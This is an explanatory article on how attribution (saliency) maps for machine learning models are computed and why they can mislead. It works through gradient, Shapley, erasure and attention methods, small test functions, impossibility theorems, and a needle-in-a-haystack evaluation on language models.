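# Why attribution maps can highlight the wrong inputs

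## What an attribution map measures and what would confirm it

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, scores each part of a model's input by how much it mattered to one output. The parts can be the words of a prompt, the pixels of an image or the columns of a table. Software often shows the scores as colours laid over the input. Developers use these maps to find out why a model made a mistake, and auditors use them to check whether a model relies on information it shouldn't use, such as a person's sex. To make a map, someone first picks a target score, which is the number to be explained. For a language model, this is usually the probability of one output word or the word's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. An attribution method then distributes credit for that number over the input.

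Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page from an interpretability research group, illustrates the idea with the prompt "The capital of France is" and the completion "Paris". Most people would expect the map to mark "France", and the page describes a similar result for the language model GPT-2, with "capital" perhaps scoring high as well. A hypothetical example, with invented numbers, shows how a map could come out differently. A model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.92. An experimenter masks one word at a time, reruns the model and notes how far that probability falls.

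| Word masked | The | capital | of | France | is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the probability of "Paris" | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

The model's answer can depend on "France", the only word that determines which capital is meant, even though the word's score is close to the bottom of this map. Suppose the experimenter replaces "France" with "Italy" and the model answers "Rome" with a probability of 0.90. This would show that the answer depends on the country. Masking "France" may still have little effect, because Paris is a very common capital in written text and a model that sees no country may favour it anyway. A reader of the map would probably conclude that the model ignored the country and guessed, but the map measures only the effect of removing the word and doesn't test whether changing the country changes the answer.

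### How the methods arrive at a score

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains why so many attribution methods exist. A prediction is one number, but a map needs a value for each part of the input, so infinitely many maps fit the same prediction. Each method uses its own assumptions to narrow the choice. In the formulas below, f is the target score, x₁ to xₙ are the parts of the input, and b is the baseline, a reference input such as all zeros.

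The gradient method takes the least computation. Its score for part i is |∂f/∂xᵢ|, the steepness of the target score f at the actual input. If xᵢ changes by a very small amount, f changes by about that amount times the steepness. Some versions keep the sign of the derivative. Because the gradient measures the slope only at the actual input, a part can matter a great deal and still score near zero if f has levelled off there.

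Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the input value, xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. If f were a plain weighted sum of its inputs, this product would be exactly what part i adds to the total, but for a real network it is an estimate. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies the method to tokens, the words and word fragments a language model takes as input, and gives the logarithm of an output's probability as one possible target score. Here each xᵢ is an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token, and implementations usually add up the products over the list.

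Integrated gradients collects slopes along a route:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

The score for part i is the average slope of f with respect to that part along a straight line from the baseline to the input, multiplied by the distance that part i moves. The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), a property known as completeness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows how much the scores depend on the baseline, using the function f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), each part gets ½. From the baseline (1, 0), the first part gets 0 because it doesn't move, and the second gets 1 because all of the change in f comes from it. Neither map contains an error, even though the model and the prediction are the same in both cases.

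Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players:

scoreᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of parts that leaves out i, and v(S) is the target score when only the parts in S are present. The formula averages the change in score from adding part i over every order in which the parts can be added one at a time. Exact computation takes 2ⁿ evaluations of v, which is generally impractical beyond about 20 parts, so the widely used SHAP software mostly estimates the values. The software also needs a rule for replacing absent parts. An "interventional" rule uses reference values regardless of the other parts, while a "conditional" rule uses values that tend to occur alongside the parts still present.

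The invented map uses erasure, which scores part i as f(x) − f(x without part i), the drop in the target score when that part is removed or masked. This equals the single Shapley term for the orders in which part i is added last. ReAgent, a variant for language models, replaces words with plausible alternatives instead of masking them.

Attention weights come from inside a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. At each layer, each position in the text gathers information from other positions, and the weight is the share that position j gets when position i gathers:

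aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√m) / Σₖ exp(qᵢ·kₖ/√m)

Here the q's and k's are lists of m numbers that the model computes for each position. Attention rollout follows the shares through the whole network by multiplying the matrices (A + I)/2 layer by layer, where A holds one layer's weights and I stands for what each position carries forward unchanged. Neither formula contains f, so the weights are the same whichever output word the map is supposed to explain. Researchers dispute how much the weights reveal about importance.

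Relevance propagation starts with the output score and passes it back through the layers:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ ] × Rⱼ

Each unit j passes its relevance Rⱼ to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed through its connection weight w, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. Wang and colleagues note that a common variant equals gradient times input up to a scaling factor, if numerical stability is ignored. Sarpong and Commey add that this equivalence holds only for simple networks without constant terms.

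All of these methods hold the trained model fixed. They differ in what else they hold fixed and in what they change.

| Method | Held fixed | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All other parts | Part i, by a vanishingly small amount |
| Gradient × input | All other parts | The same, with the slope then scaled by the size of part i |
| Integrated gradients | The baseline and the straight route | All parts together, from baseline to input |
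| Shapley values | The rule for absent parts | Which parts are present, over all orders |
| Erasure | All other parts | Part i, present or removed |
| Attention weights | The whole input and one ordinary run | Nothing |
| Relevance propagation | The whole input and one ordinary run | Nothing; a rule splits the output score |

Sarpong and Commey trace most disagreements between attribution methods to five choices: how to define a missing input, which baseline to use, which path to follow from the baseline to the actual input, which changed inputs to sample, and which rule to use to divide the score as it is passed back through the network. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found large disagreements. The median rank correlation between two maps of the same prediction was below 0.5.

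Agreement among several attribution methods is not enough to confirm a map, because the methods can all be wrong together. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the scores that methods gave to a model's internal features with the measured effects of intervening on those features. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features. In one arm of the experiment, integrated gradients, SHAP and a third method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, yet all three matched the measured effects poorly. The study covers one model, one layer and one task, so it does not show how often this happens.

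### Three claims that people rest on a map

People take a high attribution score as support for at least three different claims: that the output is sensitive to this input, that the model used this input for this answer, or that the model performs a specific computation on it. Testing each claim calls for a different intervention, which is a deliberate change to an input or an internal value to see its effect on the output.

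Sensitivity is the easiest to establish, by changing the input, keeping everything else fixed and recording the target score. The result depends on the change, so a claim that the output is sensitive to "France" is incomplete unless it names the change. In the invented example, masking "France" moves the probability of "Paris" by 0.06, while replacing it with "Italy" might move it by 0.9.

To say that a model used an input is to make a claim about how it reached the answer it gave. A model can use an input without being sensitive to its removal, or be sensitive to its removal without using it in the way the map suggests. If a text states twice, in different words, that Anna has the key, deleting either statement alone may leave the answer "Anna" unchanged, even if the model draws on both. Masking "is" in the prompt about France, on the other hand, lowers the probability of "Paris" by 0.21,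 possibly because the broken sentence no longer calls for a city name. A better test of use keeps the sentence intact, replaces only the information in question and fixes the expected answer in advance. For example, replacing "France" with "Italy" should change the answer to "Rome". A rise in the probability of "Rome" is stronger evidence than a fall in that of "Paris", since almost any damage to the prompt could cause the fall. Bau Lab recommends this swap as a check on a high score for "France", and it works equally well as a check on a low one.

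Activation patching, also known as an interchange intervention, makes the same exchange inside the model by taking an internal value from one run and putting it into another. The experimenter runs the model on the prompt with "Italy" and stores the internal values at the country's position in some layer. The experimenter then runs the model on the prompt with "France", replaces its values at that position and layer with the stored ones, and lets the rest of the computation proceed as usual. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", information about the country reaches the answer through that place. If the answer stays the same, the information may have taken another route or left that position in an earlier layer. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* similarly warns that a null result after deleting something inside a network does not show that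 no feature carries the effect, because the deletion seems to spread small changes over many features, each too small to detect.

Claiming that the model performs a specific computation requires still more evidence. Suppose the claim is that the model identifies the country and then retrieves its capital. It might instead complete a familiar sentence from memory. The swap to "Italy" cannot distinguish these explanations, because "The capital of Italy is Rome" is a familiar sentence too. An intervention for which they predict different answers would help. For example, an experimenter could take the internal value thought to represent the country from the run with "Italy" and insert it into a run on "The main language of France is". If the value represents the country regardless of the question, the answer should become "Italian". The experimenter would have to repeat this over many countries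 and questions before the claim deserved much confidence.

Even a successful patch supports weaker conclusions than people often draw from it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a model that reads "Mary gave a book to John. Mary gave a pencil to" and should continue with "John". The experimenter patches one attention head, a unit that gathers information between positions, by replacing its output with its output from a prompt where the names are swapped. If the answer shifts towards "Mary", then intervening on that head changes the behaviour under the conditions tested. This does not establish that the result holds for all similar prompts, or that this head is *the* mechanism, since other routes may produce the same behaviour. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as claiming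 more than their evidence supports. Language models did most of the annotation, so the figure is rough.

### When a map and a reader's expectation disagree

A map is plausible if it matches what a person would expect the model to use, and faithful if it reflects what the model did use. A map that highlights "France" is plausible for any model. It would score perfectly against human annotations of the evidence, even if the model answers "Paris" whichever country the prompt names. Sarpong and Commey point out that this is why evaluations against human annotations confuse the two properties.

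"What the model did use" is still vague. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a testable definition, in which an attribution is faithful relative to a model, a stated family of interventions and a tolerance. Anyone who calls a map faithful must therefore say to which interventions. The scores must predict the effects of those interventions to within the tolerance, and the interventions must produce inputs or internal states that the model's training covered. For masking, the invented map meets the first requirement, because its scores are the effects of masking, but it may fail the second if the model's training included no masked words. For swaps between countries, it fails the first.

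There are three reasons why a map may surprise its reader, and the prompt about France can illustrate each.

The map may be wrong about the model, in that its scores don't match the quantity they are supposed to estimate. This can happen if someone computes integrated gradients with too few steps, so that the scores do not add up to f(x) − f(b), or chooses a procedure whose output hardly depends on the model's weights. Recomputing the scores with more steps, or measuring some of the effects directly, can expose these errors.

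The map may accurately measure something other than what the reader wants to know. In the opening example, the masking scores were correct, but the reader took them to show the effects of swaps. A different baseline or target score can cause the same misunderstanding.

Alternatively, the expectation may be wrong about the model. Suppose the model still answers "Paris", with a probability of 0.88, after "France" is swapped for "Italy". Then it ignored the country, so the low score for "France" was accurate and the correct answer was luck. On the original prompt, this model and the one that answers "Rome" after the swap could give the same output and the same map, so only the swap can distinguish them.

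Better reporting would at least make it easier to recognise when a map applies to a different question. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for this purpose as a suggestion, not an agreed standard.

- On the question: the model and its target score; what counts as a part, and how the display transforms the scores; and the baseline.
- On the method: the rule for absence; the route or sampling design; which formal properties, such as completeness, the method satisfies; and the size of the approximation error, with random seeds.
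- On the evidence: whether the map changes when someone randomises the model's weights or its training labels; at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability; and the known failure modes that apply.

For the invented map, a reader could have learned from the baseline and the rule for absence that the scores concern a missing country. The checklist helps less with the other two reasons. Its faithfulness item requires some comparison with the model's behaviour, but no item requires a swap with a predicted answer or an intervention inside the network. The survey leaves such tests to another field. It treats what the model computes as a separate question and covers only which features mattered for a prediction.

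### Effects inside the model and effects in the world

So far, "effect" has meant an effect on the model's output. Many users of attribution instead want to know about effects in the world, such as which treatment to change or which customers to contact. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) separates the two using small simulated systems whose causes are all known. The paper defines each feature's intervention effect as E[Y | do(X = +1)] − E[Y | do(X = −1)], the average change in the real outcome Y when someone sets the feature to a high value instead of a low one. It compares this effect with SHAP scores for a model that predicts Y.

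In one system, the feature is a consequence of the outcome Y, as an antibiotic prescription is a consequence of an infection. The feature predicts Y well and gets a high SHAP score, but changing it would not change Y. The same is true of a feature that Y and another variable jointly cause. The opposite error occurs in a chain where X₁ affects X₂ and X₂ affects Y. The model needs only X₂, so X₁ gets a low score, although changing X₁ would change Y a lot. None of these scores is wrong about the model. Real effects are hard to recover from observational data, even with a tool built for it. Flaxman and colleagues train a separate network to estimate them, and on new simulated systems its estimates correlate with the truth at 0.95 when the relations are linear, but at only 0.74 in a family of systems with hidden common causes.

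Two of the 2026 papers draw a general conclusion from this kind of gap. Sarpong and Commey write that most attribution methods, including all gradient-based ones, compute associations, which become evidence about causes only under assumptions that authors rarely state. They list misreadings from published applied work, including the belief that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by that feature's score. Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's ladder, which ranks questions as association (do A and B go together?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (would B have been different in this very case?). They put feature attribution on the lowest rung, association, because nobody intervenes on the process that generated the data.

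This classification fits erasure badly. Joshi and colleagues list the erasure score, f(x) − f(x without part i), as associational evidence. But computing it requires changing the prompt and running the model again, and elsewhere in the same paper they count changes to a prompt as interventions.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) distinguish an object's true features from the numbers fed into the algorithm. Even though the causal relations among the true features may be unknown and complicated, the numbers fed in cause the output by construction, and an experimenter can set them to any value. Working out how an input affects the output therefore requires no further causal knowledge.

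Their example also shows why the rule for absence matters to Shapley values. Take the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores its second input, and suppose the two inputs are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally likely. At the input (1, 1), the output is ½ above its average. The conditional rule gives each input ¼, because seeing x₂ reveals x₁. The interventional rule gives ½ to x₁ and nothing to x₂, which correctly reflects that changing x₂ alone would not change the output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reports that researchers disagree about which result is preferable, since some want a map to show indirect influence, such as that of a feature the model never reads but that affects one it does. The paper criticizes the conditional rule for requiring a model of how the features depend on each other, and the interventional rule for feeding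 the model combinations that may never occur.

Janzing and colleagues have the better argument when the question is about the model. Erasing an input is a real intervention, and by the same reasoning a gradient gives the effect of a vanishingly small one. Attention weights come from a run in which nothing was changed. But an erasure score supports only a narrow causal claim. In the opening example, the claim is that hiding "France" with one kind of mask in one prompt lowers the probability of "Paris" by 0.06.

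## Small functions where the right answer can be computed

When an attribution map of a large model looks wrong, it is hard to tell whether the map or the reader's expectation is wrong, because nobody fully knows what the model computes. For a function of one or two variables, the formula is the whole computation, so anyone can change the inputs and compare the results with the scores. The table lists the scores for six such functions. The baseline is always zero, so erasing an input means setting it to zero. The gradient column keeps the sign of the slope.

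| Function and input | Gradient | Erasure | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| x₁x₂ at (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| x at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3x − 2x² at 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ at (1, 1), with x₂ unused | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 1 − x at 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

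### Redundant and interacting inputs

The function min(1, x₁ + x₂) adds its inputs but caps the result at 1. At (1, 1), either input alone is enough to reach the cap. The sum is 2, so a small change to either input has no effect on the output. This is called saturation, and it makes both gradients 0. Erasing x₁ leaves min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, and erasing x₂ gives the same result, so both erasure scores are also 0. Setting both inputs to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, but a reader who sees only the scores might conclude that the output depends on neither input. The same problem can occur in a language model when a text states the same fact twice.

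Integrated gradients avoids the zeros because it includes slopes from below the ceiling. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal α and their sum is 2α. The slope with respect to x₁ is 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 after that, so it averages ½. The Shapley value of x₁ is also ½, because adding x₁ first raises the output from 0 to 1 and adding it second changes nothing.

The product x₁x₂ is a different computation because it needs both inputs. As in Sarpong and Commey's example, integrated gradients gives each input ½ from a zero baseline. Adding x₁ first changes nothing, and adding it second raises the output from 0 to 1, so its Shapley value is also ½. Both methods therefore give the two functions identical maps. They would also give this map to (x₁ + x₂)/2, where each input contributes ½ regardless of the other.

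With two inputs, an input's Shapley value is the effect of adding it on its own plus half of the interaction, f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0). This gives 1 − ½ for the capped sum, 0 + ½ for the product and ½ + 0 for the average, so each input scores ½ in all three functions. Erasing one input at a time distinguishes the functions, with scores of 0, 1 and ½ for each input. Adding a run with both inputs erased covers every combination of present and absent inputs, in four runs total. Testing every combination becomes impractical with many inputs, as does computing exact Shapley values, so anyone working with a long prompt has to choose which groups of words to erase together.

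### Opposite slopes and a blind baseline

When a function has a single input, any method that satisfies completeness must give that input a score equal to the function's value at 1 minus its value at 0. This is 1 for both f(x) = x and h(x) = 3x − 2x². For h, integrated gradients averages the slope 3 − 4α from α = 0 to α = 1, which gives 3 − 2 = 1. But h peaks at 1.125 when x is 0.75 and then falls, so its slope at x = 1 is −1. Raising x from 1 to 1.1 increases f to 1.1 and decreases h to 0.88. If x were a loan applicant's income and the output an approval score, a little more income would help under one model and hurt under the other, but integrated gradients would give income the same score in both. Erasure and Shapley values with a zero baseline have the same problem, since they also compare only the two endpoints.

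The function 1 − x has an output of 1 at x = 0, and changing x to 1 would reduce the output to 0. Every method in the table except the gradient gives x a score of 0, because the input equals the baseline. Erasing x therefore changes nothing, and the path used by integrated gradients has zero length. Completeness still holds, since the scores must sum to f(0) − f(0) = 0. With a baseline of 1, integrated gradients gives x a score of (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1. Similarly, an all-black baseline for images gives black pixels a score of 0, even if the classifier recognises an object by its dark outline. A white baseline causes the same problem for white pixels.

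### Credit for an input the function never uses

The function f = x₁ ignores x₂, and every method in the table gives x₂ a score of 0. In Janzing and colleagues' example, a fair coin sets x₁, and x₂ always copies it. When both inputs are 1, Shapley values computed from conditional averages instead give each input ¼, because whichever input is revealed first raises the average output from ½ to 1 and the other adds nothing.

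The same calculation gives ¼ each for x₂ alone, for the capped sum and for the product. All four functions agree on (0, 0) and (1, 1), the only inputs that ever occur, and conditional averages use no others. To tell the functions apart, an experimenter has to break the link between the inputs:

| Input | x₁ | x₂ | min(1, x₁ + x₂) | x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

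With a trained network, this means testing it on inputs unlike any in its training data, where it may behave erratically. Also, as long as one input copies the other, which of the four functions the model computes makes no practical difference. It starts to matter when the inputs stop matching, for example when a hospital stops recording one of two measurements that used to move together.

### Why complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing

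The pair x and 3x − 2x² is an example of a general result. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for many kinds of model, using scores from a complete and linear method to infer the model's behaviour near an input is no more reliable than guessing. "Linear" means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the score its function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

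The user in the theorem wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves within a distance δ of its current value and all others stay fixed. There are two candidate answers, such as "it rises" and "it falls", and the user must choose between them from the scores alone, by any rule, including one that involves chance. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first answer when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of switching to the second when that is true. Both refer to the worst case among the models that fit the answer. A coin that picks the second answer with probability τ has a sensitivity of τ and a specificity of 1 − τ. The theorem states that every rule satisfies

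specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

so no rule can beat the coin on both counts.

Besides completeness and linearity, the proof requires that the feature can take a continuous range of values around the example and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question. The class of possible models must also include functions that behave in the specified way inside the neighbourhood and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, meet this last condition because they are piecewise linear.

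A simple construction shows why the theorem holds. Take x = 1, a neighbourhood from 0.8 to 1.2 and a baseline of zero, and let the model follow the falling line 2 − x inside the neighbourhood. A complete method must give the score f(1) − f(0) = 1 − f(0), and we can still choose f(0). If we draw a straight line from f(0) = 0 up to the value 1.2 at x = 0.8, the score is 1. If we start from f(0) = 6 instead, the score is −5, although the model is unchanged inside the neighbourhood. Any score can therefore accompany any local behaviour. The rising model f(x) = x also has a score of 1, so a rule that outputs "it falls" with probability p for this score does so for both models. It is right about the falling model with probability p and about the rising one with probability 1 − p, which is no better than random guessing.

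The gradient works when this task is made local enough, because it measures the slope at the example and ignores the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, if the changes are small enough, the gradient can perfectly distinguish a nearly flat model from a steeper one, while complete and linear methods still do no better than guessing.

A worst case might be too rare to matter, so they also average over a simple family of models, axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. Under suitable baselines, the score at x = 1 has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of these models. For example, with n = 2 and baseline values that average 0 and whose squares average 0.6, the score is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs disagree when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

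Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks on eight datasets, made up of five tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone, and three image collections. They trained ten networks on each dataset and chose 20 test examples from it. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output at 20 points. Then they used the attribution scores, with 40 different cut-offs, to predict whether raising the feature gave a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output varied unusually much. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tables, the gradient sometimes did much better, as did two other local methods, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a linear model around the input). On the images, no method clearly beat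 guessing. In a poster, Bilodeau and colleagues also warn about measuring success by plain accuracy, because even guesses can be right more than 50% of the time when one answer is more common than the other.

Running the model directly works better. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, and the user wants to detect any change of size ε within the neighbourhood. Sampling n values of the feature and running the model on each gives a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of

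1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that may move together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

The scores themselves can be correct even where the theorem applies. A score of 1 for 3x − 2x² is the difference between the outputs at 0 and 1, and the mistake is to read it as a slope. People do make such inferences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the measured survival outcome. The methods can still be reliable for users who know more about the model. If it is linear, for instance, all the methods tested recover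 its behaviour. Methods that the theorem leaves out can fail too. Erasure is one of these because it is not complete, as its totals of 0 and 2 for the capped sum and the product show, but it also fails on x and 3x − 2x². The formal result is for continuous features, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete ones with enough values. None of their experiments used a language model.

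### A top score for an input that cannot change the answer

Another line of criticism uses functions whose inputs are all 0 or 1, so a computer can check every case. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a classifier that outputs 1 when x₄ is 1 and exactly two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1, and outputs 0 otherwise. At (1, 1, 1, 1) the output is 0, because all three of the first inputs are 1. Setting any one of those three to 0 changes the output to 1, while setting x₄ to 0 leaves it at 0.

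Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the output. Here the only such set is {x₁, x₂, x₃}, so x₄ is irrelevant. To compute Shapley values, they define the value of a set of known features as the average output over all ways of filling in the other features, with 0 and 1 equally likely.

| How many of x₁, x₂, x₃ are known | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
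|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output, x₄ unknown | 3/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Average output, x₄ known to be 1 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Gain from adding x₄ | 3/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

Over all orders, x₄ is equally likely to come after none, one, two or three of the others, so its score is the average of the bottom row, 11/64 or about 0.17. All four scores must add up to 0 − 3/16, which leaves −23/64 for the other three inputs, or about −0.12 each. The irrelevant feature, x₄, therefore has the largest score in absolute value. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such classifiers exist for any number of features from four up.

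Correlation doesn't cause this, because the inputs are independent. A zero baseline doesn't help either, since it gives x₄ a score of ¼ and the others −1/12 each. When nothing else is known, learning that x₄ is 1 doubles the chance of an output of 1, from 3/16 to 3/8, and the positive score reflects this. Unlike x₂ in f = x₁, which never matters, x₄ matters at some inputs, but not at this one.

Because of this averaging, a person's map can change when only the model's predictions for other people change. *Explainability is Not a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2024) gives the example of a decision tree that predicts how many extra-curricular activities a student takes up. For honours students the prediction is always 1. For an honours student from a city who studies science, the Shapley values are 0 for honours status, 0.08 for the urban home and −0.5 for the field of study. Lowering the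 predictions for arts students outside the honours programme from 4 and 7 activities to 2 and 3 leaves the science student's prediction unchanged, but her scores become 0.28, 0.03 and −0.22, which moves honours status from last place to first. The paper also checks all non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs. In more than 99% of them, an irrelevant feature has a non-zero score for at least one input case. That figure mostly shows how different the two notions are, since even a tiny non-zero score counts.

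In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, the same research group (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) narrows its criticism to the value function, the rule that assigns a number to each set of known features. They argue that Shapley's way of dividing credit is not at fault. They replace the average output with a value of 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. For the four-input classifier, only sets containing x₁, x₂ and x₃ then have a value of 1, so the scores become ⅓ for each of those three inputs and 0 for x₄.

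The new value function from Létoffé and colleagues fixes the problem for anyone who wants to know which features guarantee the prediction. It is weaker as evidence that ordinary Shapley values mislead in general, because they define "misleading" as disagreeing with relevance, and their function uses the same guarantee that defines relevance. That guarantee is also strict, because one exception among a million possible inputs breaks it, however unlikely that input is in practice.

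The choice can matter a great deal on real data. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, compared SHAP's rankings with those of nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the new scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, average agreement on the top features ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 on ten tabular datasets and was 0 on images of handwritten digits. The paper describes this as essentially no correlation, which fits the digits but not the tabular datasets with the highest agreement. Low agreement doesn't show which tool is better, because they estimate different quantities.

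### Correlated features and retrained models

Correlated features cause a further problem when someone wants a single ranking that stays the same after retraining. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that such a ranking cannot be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking places feature j above feature k whenever the model's attribution scores do, whether or not those scores reflect what the model used. A stable ranking is the same for every model in the class, and a complete ranking orders every pair of features. "Complete" here does not mean that the scores add up.

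The theorem has one condition, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. For every pair of features j and k in a correlated group, the class must contain one model in which j scores above k and another in which k scores above j. A complete ranking must put one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so the ranking is unfaithful to one of them. In the copied coin flip, for example, the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ make identical predictions on all the data, but their gradients rank the inputs in opposite orders.

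Correlation alone doesn't guarantee this condition. Caraker and colleagues derive it from symmetry. They assume that swapping the two features leaves the data distribution unchanged, that the class contains the swapped version of each of its models, and that at least one model scores the features unequally. The swapped model then has the same expected error but ranks the features in the opposite order. They extend the argument to randomised training that treats the features alike, but they prove only informally that exact ties almost never happen. They list three ways to avoid the result: zero correlation, training that always produces the same model, and algorithms with a built-in preference among features. Zero correlation seems unlikely to help, because the symmetry argument never uses the correlation. Two independent features of equal importance could swap places in the same way.

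Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their remedy, DASH, averages the SHAP scores of many separately trained models and accepts ties between features that the data cannot separate. They report that with at least 25 models, fewer than 1% of comparisons flip. The average describes what models trained on the data tend to use, which can differ from what a particular model uses. If a bank has deployed f = x₁ and the average also includes models that compute x₂, DASH may report a tie, even though changing x₂ would never alter the bank's decisions. The theorem doesn't rule out explaining that one model, because it allows a different ranking for each model.

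## A password hidden in a long text

The correct map for a language model can't be worked out from a short formula, as it can for min(1, x₁ + x₂). But an experimenter can write a prompt in which only one sentence contains the answer and check whether a map highlights that sentence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* with the "needle in a haystack" test, which developers normally use to see whether a model can retrieve one fact from a long text.

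Each prompt consists of a system prompt telling the model to be helpful and brief, a long filler passage, and a question. In the printed example, the filler is an essay about a weekend on an island off the coast of Maine. The researchers insert a secret message somewhere in the filler, "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'", and the question asks for that password. They first make sure that the model answers correctly. Because the place is invented, the model can't know its password from training, so a correct answer is good evidence that it read the message. Each attribution method then scores every token of the prompt, with the output "Yin" as the target.

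The researchers grade each map by its hit ratio:

hit ratio = (score on the system prompt, secret message and question) / (total score)

A hit ratio of 1 means that the filler gets no score. A map could have a hit ratio of 1 without marking the password if it gave its entire score to the words "You are a helpful". The paper doesn't explain how negative scores, which several methods produce, enter the total.

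### Results by method and length

Most of the tests used the model Llama-2-7B. The methods include gradient size, gradient times input, and attention rollout. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values from a random sample of token subsets. Token Distribution Dynamics (TDD) converts the model's internal values into predictions over its vocabulary and tracks how these predictions change. AtMan changes the attention to individual tokens and measures the effect on the output. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduced AT2, which combines the attention weights of many heads in proportions learned from the effects of removing text.

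The table gives hit ratios in percent, averaged over positions of the secret message from 10% to 90% of the way through the text. The first row shows the hit ratio for a map that gives every token the same score.

| Method | Llama-2, 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | Mistral-7B, 1,000 tokens | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.5 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| Gradient size | 11.5 | 8.2 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 1.2 |
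| Gradient × input | 12.2 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 1.8 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7 | 14.8 | 9.9 | 5.2 | 15.5 | 3.7 |
| TDD | 15.6 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 3.4 | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| AtMan | 19.9 | 16.7 | 12.7 | 4.3 | 20.2 | 3.1 |
| AT2 | 21.2 | 18.3 | 12.3 | 6.6 | 20.4 | 5.6 |

Even at 1,000 tokens, the best of these methods puts almost four fifths of its score on the filler. Zhang and colleagues write that several methods approach the level of equal scores beyond 2,000 tokens. That description fits the two gradient methods best. Gradient times input is close to that level at 2,000 tokens and below it at 4,000, while AT2 is still at 3.5 times that level at 4,000.

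The paper finds that attribution methods misplace 94% to 99% of the score in 10,000-token prompts on Mistral-7B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers did not test Llama-2 beyond 4,000 tokens.

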